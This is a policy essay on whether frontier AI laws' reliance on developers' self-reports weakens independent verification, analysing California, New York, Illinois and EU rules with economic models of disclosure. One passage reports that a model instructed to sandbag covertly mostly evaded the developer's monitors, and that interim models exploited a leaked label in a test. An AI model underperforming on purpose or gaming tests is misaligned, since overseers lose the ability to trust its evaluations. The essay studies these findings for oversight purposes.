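# Does regulatory reliance on AI developers' self-reports crowd out independent verification?

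## What developers report and what independent checking adds

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. A small number of companies build such models, and they know far more than anyone else about what the models can do and how they might cause harm. Most frontier AI rules therefore require these companies to document what they know. A developer sets out which dangers it looks for, tests its own model and reports the results. A self-report is any document in which a developer describes or assesses the safety of its own model or practices.

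Independent verification means that a party the developer does not control checks the developer's claims, using evidence it gathers or tests itself. Regulators' reliance on self-reports could weaken this verification by making it seem unnecessary, or strengthen it by giving outsiders specific claims to check.

### The documents and who reads them

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what it then does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, tracks biological and chemical capability, hacking capability, and AI's ability to improve itself, with thresholds named High and Critical.

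Developers publish a model card with a particular model. Many call it a "system card", though Brundage and colleagues note that the contents overlap in practice. A card usually has a little on training data, a great many test results, a description of safeguards and the developer's conclusion about risk. Some laws require a transparency report with each new model, and developers often use the card to meet that requirement.

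A risk assessment gives the reasoning behind the conclusion. It covers who could misuse the model or how it could go wrong by itself, what the tests showed, how much the safeguards help and how much danger remains. Only part of this appears in the card, and the rest stays inside the company. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, calls for all of these documents in some form. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists a published framework, transparency reports and rolling summaries of the developer's internal assessments of catastrophic risk.

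Regulators, business customers, investors, insurers and outside researchers all read these documents. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* says that good reporting of tests lets these readers compare systems and decide whether to deploy them. Brundage and colleagues doubt that public documents are enough for this. They argue that the documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results, and that some of the missing details have to stay confidential.

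### One claim, from the test to the regulator

A developer might claim that its model gives no meaningful help with building a biological weapon. OpenAI has made a narrower claim since July 2025, when it released the first model that it treated as High in biology, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that Astra, released in September 2026, is High but not Critical. High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Critical means that it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a person. This section focuses on the claim that Astra is not Critical, because that is the reassuring part of OpenAI's conclusion.

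No one will run the real experiment, so OpenAI has to choose substitute tests, and that choice is the first point at which an outsider could check the claim. OpenAI assumes that the hard part of reaching Critical is inventing and designing something new, so it has the model predict the results of laboratory experiments in biology. It used to run three such tests; for Astra it dropped two and added three. The reasons for dropping the two look sound. In one, interim versions of the model had worked out how many answers were correct from a label left in the test's software. The other treated a different AI model's predictions as the truth, without laboratory results to support them. Astra also fell far short of the threshold on both, so the conclusion does not depend on dropping them. It is harder to say whether the new tests are good substitutes. One concerns a virus that infects only bacteria,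 and OpenAI concedes that this test is not directly relevant to the threat.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. For the Critical tests, it also ran a version without that training. For the High tests, it counted refusals as correct answers, which can decide the result. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80 percent, Astra scored 63 percent before this adjustment and 90 percent after. OpenAI describes all its scores as lower bounds, since better prompting or further training might get more out of the model. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it, the company's monitors mostly missed it, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that did this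 covertly. An outsider who repeated the tests would face the same difficulty but could try other methods of elicitation.

The raw results are the transcripts and logs behind the scores. OpenAI found the leaked label by analysing transcripts, and a reader with only the scores could not have found it. Astra scored exactly zero on the same test, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6 percent, and that unexpected drop is a reason to want the transcripts. Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this material, because details of biological tests can help people who intend harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), recommends that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body and print that body's statement in the report.

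An outsider did check some of Astra's numbers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, ran its own 322-question virology test on a pre-release version, and OpenAI ran the same test in-house. SecureBio got 57.8 percent, leaving out the questions that the model refused. OpenAI got 55.8 percent, or 63.1 percent with refusals counted as correct; recalculated in SecureBio's way, OpenAI's figures come to roughly 60 percent. That is decent agreement. It supports the High rating, though, and has little bearing on "not Critical", which rests on these four tests:

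| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The summary interprets these numbers using thresholds that OpenAI set itself. For the three new tests, OpenAI relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the last test. It calls the thresholds preliminary and hard to set. Going from "short of four thresholds" to "not Critical" takes a further judgement. Readers can examine much of this from the published text alone. The checklist by McCaslin and colleagues includes whether a report states which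 results would rule a capability in or out, what would falsify its conclusion, and whether anyone disagreed about the interpretation.

SecureBio's other tests give a somewhat different picture of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529, 0.30 and 0.43 on the first three tests in the table, and Astra's scores on two of them were barely different. On SecureBio's task of rebuilding published biological AI models from the papers that describe them, a version of Astra without refusal training reached 83 percent of the published performance, against 69 percent for Sol. These results do not overturn the conclusion of "not Critical", but they suggest that the answer depends a good deal on who picks the tests.

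The company then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. OpenAI released Astra with its High safeguards in place. To check such a decision, an outsider would need to know how long the staff had to interpret the results, who objected and how the objection was handled. Finding this out requires internal records and interviews, because querying the model can't reveal it.

Under a law like SB 53, a regulator receives the end of this chain, a published report and a summary of an internal assessment. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature expects reporting to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. A regulator can monitor with only these documents, but to assess, it would have to take the choice of tests, the effort put into them and the raw results on trust, or get someone to examine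 them.

### Who does the checking, and what they check

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) places evaluators on a spectrum of independence. First-party evaluation is done by the developer, second-party evaluation by a contractor the developer hires, and third-party evaluation by an outsider with no such tie. People use these labels inconsistently. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) observes that some would call a hired consultant a third party, while others would deny that such an audit is external at all because of who pays.

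Evaluators can also depend on developers for more than payment. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for an independent evaluator: freedom to choose methods and publish findings without undue influence, the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep going over time. SecureBio does well on the first. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on the model before Astra, states that OpenAI switched off its content filters for the testers and offered advice on elicitation, and that the testers kept control of their methods. Its ability to run tests is more limited, because a developer decides who gets access to an unreleased model and for how long. SecureBio got four business days with Astra, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, while a standard that several evaluators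 have adopted describes at least 20 as often necessary. SecureBio's work still counts as independent verification of what Astra can do in biology, within the limits of those four days.

Brundage and colleagues argue for outside checks because developers cannot foresee every risk of their own systems and are under commercial pressure to find them safe. They cite as evidence tests by British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier developers, also sees a role for third parties in confirming safety claims, adding methods of their own and supplying expertise that a company lacks, though only "where appropriate".

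Outside checks also differ in what they examine. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) follows the ISO standards in using "audit" for processes and "evaluate" for products. A compliance auditor at OpenAI would ask whether the company ran the tests its framework calls for and had the promised safeguards working at launch. A tester would ask whether Astra can help an expert make something terrible. If its thresholds were lax enough, a company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. It could also fail the audit for skipping a step, even if its model were harmless. Brundage and colleagues add that some claims are too empty to be worth verifying, such as that a company "thought about safety" before a release. They want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own words.

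### What crowding out means

The crowding-out claim is that regulatory reliance on developers' self-reports causes less independent verification to take place than would have without that reliance, all else equal.

Only V is observable, so the claim is easy to get wrong. Suppose outsiders run ten serious tests of frontier models in a year. Ten may be far too few, but if they would have run six without the reporting rules, the rules have increased verification. If they would have run thirty, the rules may have prevented twenty tests. A low V is consistent with either effect. A misleading self-report is a reason to want more outside checks, but it doesn't show whether there would otherwise have been more. Showing crowding out requires evidence about V₀, which usually comes from comparing places or periods with and without the reliance, or from industries with a longer record.

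Judgments about crowding out also depend a good deal on the alternative one has in mind, and people who disagree are sometimes just using different baselines. SB 53 followed the veto of a stricter bill, SB 1047, and analysts for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch". A reporting law can look like a loss compared with a tougher law that might have passed, but may look like a gain compared with no law at all.

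Reliance on self-reports could weaken independent verification in at least four ways, and any of them could occur without the others. Legislators may see less need to require outside tests once developers have a duty to report. Funders may give less to outside testing if they believe developers already do enough. Developers may give testers less access if they can answer requests by pointing to their cards. The least visible effect is that regulators may lose expertise, since an agency that receives finished conclusions has less reason to employ people who could reach them unaided. The European Commission, by contrast, is adding to its capacity for testing, even though European rules also rely on developers' documents. It has engaged a consortium that includes SecureBio for three years to supply and develop tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

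Crowding in is the rival claim that V is greater than V₀ because self-reports lead to more independent verification. The idea predates the laws; *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggested in 2020 that third-party auditing could build on model cards. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argue that reporting lets outside experts verify developers' claims, and that this scrutiny pushes less cautious companies to invest more in safety. The Astra card fits the idea in a small way, since OpenAI published its own virology score and SecureBio's in the same document, where anyone can compare them. To call this crowding in, one would have to know whether OpenAI would have let SecureBio test the model without a card to publish.

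## What frontier AI laws require developers to report and who checks it

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others have signed. All four rely on documents that developers write about themselves. They differ most in whether anyone outside the company must check those documents.

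| Regime | What the developer files | Who receives it | Which outsiders check | Maximum penalty for a false statement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports | The public; the Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries and incident reports | None required; the developer discloses any involvement | $1 million | January 1, 2026 |
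| New York, amended RAISE Act | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | None required; the developer discloses any involvement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as New York, plus an audit report | The public; the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | An auditor whom the developer hires, on compliance only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 2027 for the ownership statement; 2028 for the framework and audit |
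| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Safety framework and a report on each model | The European Commission's AI Office | External evaluators, with two exemptions; the Commission can also test | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The state laws cover the same handful of companies. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

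### The template in California and New York

SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of models that only its own staff use. The developer decides the content, so a company with lax thresholds complies as long as it describes them and sticks to them. It can also loosen them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

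The two provisions on outside evaluators require the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the transparency report to summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. Neither provision obliges a developer to use outside evaluators. On a natural reading, a company that used none could comply by disclosing that.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. It also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It must review the incident reports, but it has no duty to examine frameworks or transparency reports and no power to test models. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Public.Law's *Business and Professions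 Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the full text for five years.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. To win a case, the Attorney General would probably need the raw test results and evidence of what the staff believed when they wrote the report. The most likely source for either is an employee. The law protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents, but it doesn't protect contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing that September, notes that late amendments removed contractors from the protection, so outside testers and auditors who report a problem to the state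 lack it.

New York closely follows California. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. It also cuts the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and makes large developers pay its running costs. The office can write rules, consider further reporting requirements and recommend changes to the law in a yearly report from 2028. This will at least give New York a place to build expertise, although the Act gives the office no authority to test models.

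### What the Illinois auditor examines

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. Under the Act, this requirement applies every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

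The developer picks and pays the auditor, an arrangement critics of auditing in other industries have long objected to. The Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits payment that depends on the findings. It also requires the auditor to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes.

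The required audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which requires companies to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, send summaries of internal risk assessments to the state, and avoid false statements. It doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because those are in other sections. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff real power.

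The audit would check only compliance, so it would not assess whether OpenAI's thresholds for GPT-6 Astra were sensible. An auditor would also struggle to find that a company had broken a vague commitment. California's July 2025 draft addressed this by requiring auditors to list every passage of a framework that was too unclear to judge, but the Illinois Act has no such requirement.

Section 10 could lead an auditor to go further. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with it. A conscientious auditor might decide to examine the evidence behind a claim such as "not Critical" and ask for transcripts and internal analyses. But because of the good-faith exception, an auditor could stop after finding that the staff had reasonable grounds for what they wrote. The Act also mentions access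 to "materials" but not to the model. How much Illinois audits examine will probably depend on the first few auditors and on what "generally accepted auditing standards" comes to mean in a field that has almost no such standards.

The state sees less than the auditor does. Under the Illinois Act, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If either of them asks for access to the report, the Act again provides for redactions. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand unredacted copies. The Illinois Act also doesn't require a developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. A bad report can still have consequences, because a developer's failure to follow its own framework is itself a violation, and the Attorney General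 would have the report as evidence.

### External evaluators in the European code

Of the four regimes, only the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) calls for outsiders to test the model itself. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and following the voluntary Code is one way to show compliance. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report with their test results and their reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The AI Office therefore receives much more information than an American state does.

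Under Appendix 3.5, signatories also commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, and to giving these evaluators adequate access, information and time. A developer may skip the outside tests for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. It may also skip them if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

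Both exemptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating every outside test for a minor update would waste the time of the few testers available, and a developer can't hire evaluators if there are none. But the developer itself compares its model with the reference model, so its own assessment determines whether anyone else assesses the model. This is about as direct a way as any in these texts for a self-report to lead to missing verification. The exemption for developers that can't find evaluators applies most easily where evaluators are scarcest, which may well be in the fields where outside assessment would be most useful.

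The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It can also do so to check a provider's compliance, but only if the information it has obtained from the provider is insufficient. A report that looks complete could therefore delay a compliance evaluation that an incomplete one would have triggered. The Commission gained its power to fine these providers only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement practice to examine.

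### Why legislators began with disclosure

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a working group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. Its June 2025 report supplied much of the reasoning behind SB 53. The group started from the premise that developers know more than outsiders about their technology, and compared them to the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it. A legislature that knows little about an industry has good reason to learn what the industry knows before writing detailed rules, and requiring disclosure is an inexpensive way to do so.

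Outside testing was also immature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a July hearing, quotes the group's summary of the public comments it received. Commenters worried about the shortage of third-party evaluators, the lack of standards and of a proper science of measurement, and the difficulty of getting access to models. Requiring audits under those conditions might have produced many bad ones, which could do more harm than no audits if regulators and customers trusted them.

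The political argument for disclosure was that a bill with audits had already failed, and disclosure was easier to pass because it required less. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It also argued that without a legal duty, companies under competitive pressure would have growing incentives to cut back on safety work and disclosure. On this view, SB 53 mainly stops the existing documents from getting worse or disappearing.

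Disclosure could also make later checks easier. The July committee analysis argues that once developers publish their capability thresholds, outside experts can test models against those thresholds to see whether the reports were accurate. The Illinois legislature seems to have had a similar aim when it required large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims".

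The working group wanted third-party assessment as well as disclosure, partly because outsiders are more numerous and varied than any company's staff. Like Brundage and colleagues, it doubted that developers could foresee every risk on their own. The committee agreed, and compared letting companies assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams.

The main disagreement was over timing. Opponents could point out that there were too few auditors for a mandate. The committee replied that governments can help create a market that serves the public, and that a mandate with a distant start date would give auditors a reason to set up in business. On timing, the committee's argument seems stronger, since auditors might never enter a market that has no customers. But it doesn't address the worry about standards, because a deadline can attract more auditors without giving them reliable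 methods of measurement.

### How the audit clauses disappeared and came back

If relying on self-reports displaces independent verification politically, legislators should become less willing to require audits once they have reports. The history of four bills is a rough test of this.

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance, with a new state board setting the audit standards. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In the long extract from his veto message quoted in the committee's analyses, Newsom objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and lacked a basis in evidence, but he doesn't mention audits. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the audit requirement caused the bill to fail.

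SB 53 had no audit clause when it reached the Assembly committee in July 2025, and the committee added one. From 2030, an auditor would have reported each year on whether the developer had followed its own protocol, and would have sent a summary directly to the Attorney General. Auditors who broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $10,000. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the tougher bill unanimously despite industry objections.

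The clause had been removed by early September. The committee's second analysis says this was done "to address opposition concerns" and lists the other changes made at the same time. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would no longer have to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and would instead give the state confidential summaries.

The bill's disclosure rules about outside testing also became narrower. The July version would have required a developer that hired evaluators to disclose how much access they had before release, how long they had it, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public. The developer would also have had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce its own assessments. The final law requires disclosure only of the extent of third-party involvement.

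The amendments weakened both the audit and reporting requirements, which makes a simple trade of audits for disclosure hard to believe. Such a trade would probably have maintained or strengthened the reporting duties. Neither committee analysis contains an argument that good reports make audits unnecessary, and the second notes that the deleted clause had matched the working group's recommendations. More likely, companies and trade groups opposed the whole burden and the bill's author gave up what he had to. Disclosure may still have mattered as a fallback, because keeping a framework and a transparency report gave him something to show for a bill without audits. Without that option, he might have fought harder for audits or ended up with no law.

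New York's law is harder to interpret, partly because accounts of it conflict. Some news reports have said that the final version kept a single audit. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audit obligations among the law's duties, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that the final version omits third-party audits. The amended text confirms MultiState's account. It replaces the whole earlier article, and none of the new sections requires a yearly or one-time audit. As in California, developers must describe their use of third parties and disclose how far evaluators were involved. The office may consider further "reporting or publication requirements", but that power would be an odd basis for ordering an audit. JD Supra's article may describe a different stage of the bill, since it gives a start date of July 1, 2027,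 where the amended Act has January 1.

The history of New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence for political displacement. The legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its entire text with California's law, SB 53, and the compromise took over much of California's wording. SB 53 thus gave a governor who wanted a lighter law a text to copy, already endorsed by another large state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts that Newsom had offered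 it as a blueprint for other states.

New York may not have lost the audit clause by copying California's law. The California committee's July analysis says that the RAISE Act required independent audits, but its footnote links to the "A" version of the bill, and the text New York later repealed was the "B" version. MultiState also places the audits in the initial proposal and earlier drafts. The clause may therefore have been removed before the legislature's final vote, when no state yet had a disclosure law to replace it. New York did give up much larger fines when it copied California, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

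Illinois then passed an audit requirement, less than ten months after SB 53 became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Act as using the same core template as the other two states' laws, and large parts of the text are identical. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls independent verification a new requirement that builds on the existing disclosure frameworks. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that it passed with broad support from both parties. This counts against the strong version of the displacement claim, because two states had already adopted disclosure without audits, and the third reused much of their wording and added an audit requirement.

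Supporters of SB 53 who called it a first step can fairly claim this as a success. Disclosure also made audits more practical, because auditors need written commitments to check whether a company kept them. It is unclear whether disclosure made Illinois legislators more willing to require audits. Models became far more capable between the summer of 2025 and the summer of 2026, which could have shifted opinion even without SB 53. The two developers may have supported the bill because a compliance audit of documents they already publish is a modest burden. One case in which audits followed disclosure isn't enough to separate these explanations.

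Illinois's mandatory audits begin in 2028. For companies that both texts would cover, that is two years earlier than California's audits would have begun under the July 2025 version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, about two years before Illinois. California's September amendments to SB 53 removed the state's only scheduled audit mandate, so a firm deciding in late 2025 whether to train AI auditors could no longer count on the business that mandate would have created. It also could not have known that Illinois would adopt a mandate the following July.

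All of the audit clauses concerned compliance. None of these state bills would have given an outsider the right to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so legislators had no such requirement to drop. Reliance on developers' tests might have kept one from being drafted, but so might the shortage of testers, and the legislative record is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

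### Rules for auditors, a voluntary accord and Congress

California has since returned to AI auditing with two bills and an executive order, none of which requires a developer to undergo an audit. SB 813 would set up a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission and define who counts as an AI auditor. The California State Assembly's 2026 analysis lists individuals, partnerships, universities, nonprofits and corporations. The bill also provides for "advanced" safety standards for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting misconduct. Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 also deals with auditors.

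Regulating auditors before requiring audits makes some sense, because a main objection to an audit mandate in 2025 was the lack of standards. If a later legislature revives the audit requirement dropped from SB 53, it can refer to a defined profession. But a register gives developers no reason to hire the auditors on it, beyond whatever customers, insurers or other states ask for. For now, Illinois is likely to create more work for California's auditors than California's own measures will.

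The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is voluntary. It may influence what companies do, but a developer that doesn't follow it breaks no law, and state officials can't use it to demand an audit or a test.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It comes closest to the access that outside evaluators have been asking for, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

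A weaker federal law could still affect state requirements, depending on how each state's act is worded. New York's office may accept compliance with a federal rule in place of the state's own duty to report incidents. Illinois lets a developer satisfy its whole Act by complying with a federal law that the state has designated, but the state may designate only a law that requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. A federal law that required only reports would therefore leave the Illinois audit in force unless Congress expressly overrode the states.

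## When a reporting duty reduces outside checking and when it increases it

California and New York require developers to report on their models but let them decide whether anyone checks the reports. How well that works depends partly on whether a developer has a reason to tell the truth, and partly on whether regulators, customers and funders still want outside checks once they have a report. Economists have fairly simple models of both. The two are connected because much of a developer's reason to tell the truth is the risk that an outsider will find a problem it didn't report.

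### Why a developer would report a hazard

Suppose a developer finds before release that its new model has a dangerous capability, and nobody else knows. Reporting the capability is expensive because the launch may be delayed, extra safeguards cost money, and some customers may go elsewhere. Hiding it avoids these losses unless someone finds out, in which case the developer loses much more than it would have by reporting.

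Call the cost of disclosure D and the total loss if caught L. The detection probability, p, is the chance that someone other than the developer discovers that the report was false or incomplete. A developer that cares only about money will report the hazard if

D ≤ pL

In a hypothetical case, D is $20 million and L is $100 million. There is a 10 percent chance that an employee exposes the hazard and an independent 22 percent chance that outside testers find it. The probability p that at least one of these happens is about 0.3, so hiding the hazard costs about $30 million on average, and the developer reports it because reporting costs only $20 million. Without the testers, p falls to 0.1 and hiding costs $10 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. The developer's choice changes at p = D/L, which is 0.2 here.

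The developer has the same duty to report in both cases, and the regulator gets the same kind of document. The dishonest report looks better because it lists one fewer hazard. If the regulator tested less because the report looked better, it would lower p further.

The $1 million maximum fine for a first violation under the American state laws can't secure honesty here, because even if detection were certain, a developer with nothing else to lose would rather pay $1 million than $20 million. Nearly all of L has to come from other losses, such as lawsuits, lost customers or tougher regulation, which depend on how much the public hears and how much it cares. The European maximum of 3 percent of turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion, which would make reporting worthwhile at any p above about 0.07.

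The condition applies only to hazards that the developer knows about. A developer that never tested for a hazard has nothing to disclose about it, and if D is large, it has some reason not to test. The detection probability also varies by hazard, and the developer usually knows better than anyone which hazards outsiders would miss.

People are also somewhat more honest than the condition implies. In a laboratory experiment by Friesen and Gangadharan (2012), *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, participants did a production task and reported their own accidents. Reporting was compulsory for some and voluntary for others. Dishonesty was common under both rules, but participants reported more accidents when they had to, which the researchers attribute to a dislike of lying. This is a point in favour of laws like SB 53 over voluntary promises, although a participant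 deciding whether to lie about a small accident is in a very different position from a company deciding whether to delay a product.

### Admissions and reassurances

The honesty condition comes from the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analysed an authority that can examine people for violations but has to pay for each examination. A violator who reports always pays a penalty r and avoids examination. A violator who stays silent faces examination with probability p and, if examined, pays a larger penalty s. Violators report if r ≤ ps. If the authority sets r equal to ps, the average penalty is the same whether or not violators report, so people commit the same number of violations as before, but the authority no longer has to examine those who report.

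So in this model self-reporting is supposed to reduce checking, and the reduction is a pure saving. How much checking should remain is less obvious. Suppose each firm's gain from a violation lies somewhere between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely, and the largest possible penalty is $1 million. The formulas in the paper then give the following best policies for 100 firms:

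| Harm from one violation | Cost of one examination | Examinations without self-reporting | Examinations with self-reporting | Chance of examination for a firm that reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $100,000 | 30 | 11 | 33% |
| $800,000 | $100,000 | 70 | 44 | 67% |
| $400,000 | $500,000 | 0 | 4 | 20% |

In the top row, self-reporting cuts the number of examinations by almost two-thirds, but the chance that a firm that reports nothing will be examined rises slightly, from 30 to 33 percent. In the bottom row, examinations are too expensive for the authority to run any if it has to pick from all 100 firms. They become worthwhile once the violators have reported themselves and only the silent firms are left to examine. Kaplow and Shavell prove that this result holds generally in their model, where the best amount of examination is always above zero with self-reporting but can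 be zero without it.

The model also implies that an inspection budget could be hard to defend. If the penalties are right, every violator reports, so inspectors find no violations at the firms they examine. After years of visits with no findings, a legislator looking for savings could easily conclude that the visits were useless. But if the visits stopped, p would fall to zero and violators would have no reason to report.

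I think the most important difference from AI regulation is in what the reports contain.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a report is an admission of wrongdoing, and the authority checks only those who have not reported. Most of what a frontier developer files is reassurance, such as a framework describing its precautions or a card concluding that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as High in biology is something like an admission, since it committed the company to extra safeguards, but the finding that GPT-6 Astra is not Critical is a denial. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning implies that the admission needs little checking, and that a developer making the denial should face the same probability of detection as one that reports nothing. A regulator that checks less because a report is reassuring is therefore doing the opposite of what their model recommends. The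 incident reports that all three state laws require come closest to the admissions in the model.

Their explanations for why people often fail to report apply fairly well to AI developers. The reward for self-reporting may be too small given the odds of getting caught. Some people underestimate those odds, and others don't realise that they have done anything reportable. Some know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. This last case seems the most worrying for AI, because a developer can keep a model inside the company, where outsiders have no access to it.

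### Whether a better report leaves less to check

A regulator, insurer or customer wants some level of assurance that a model is safe, which can come partly from the developer's report and partly from outside checking. Better reports can raise or lower the demand for outside checking, depending on how the two combine to provide that assurance.

They may do the same job, so that more of one makes up for less of the other. Economists call such goods substitutes. If r now stands for the quality of the report and v for the amount of outside checking, then

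assurance = r + v

Suppose a regulator requires 10 units of assurance, counting both the developer's report and outside checks. If the report counts as 8 units instead of 4, outsiders need to supply only 2 units instead of 6 to reach the same total. If each unit of outside checking adds five percentage points to the detection probability, p, then p falls from 0.3 to 0.1. This is the same fall as in the earlier example, so a developer that would have disclosed its hazard now hides it.

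Report and check may instead depend on each other, which makes them complements:

assurance = r × v

Suppose assurance equals the quality of a developer's report multiplied by the amount of outside checking. A report that nobody checks then provides no assurance, and neither does a check with no stated claim to test. Raising the report's quality from 4 to 8 doubles the assurance added by each extra unit of checking, from 4 units to 8.

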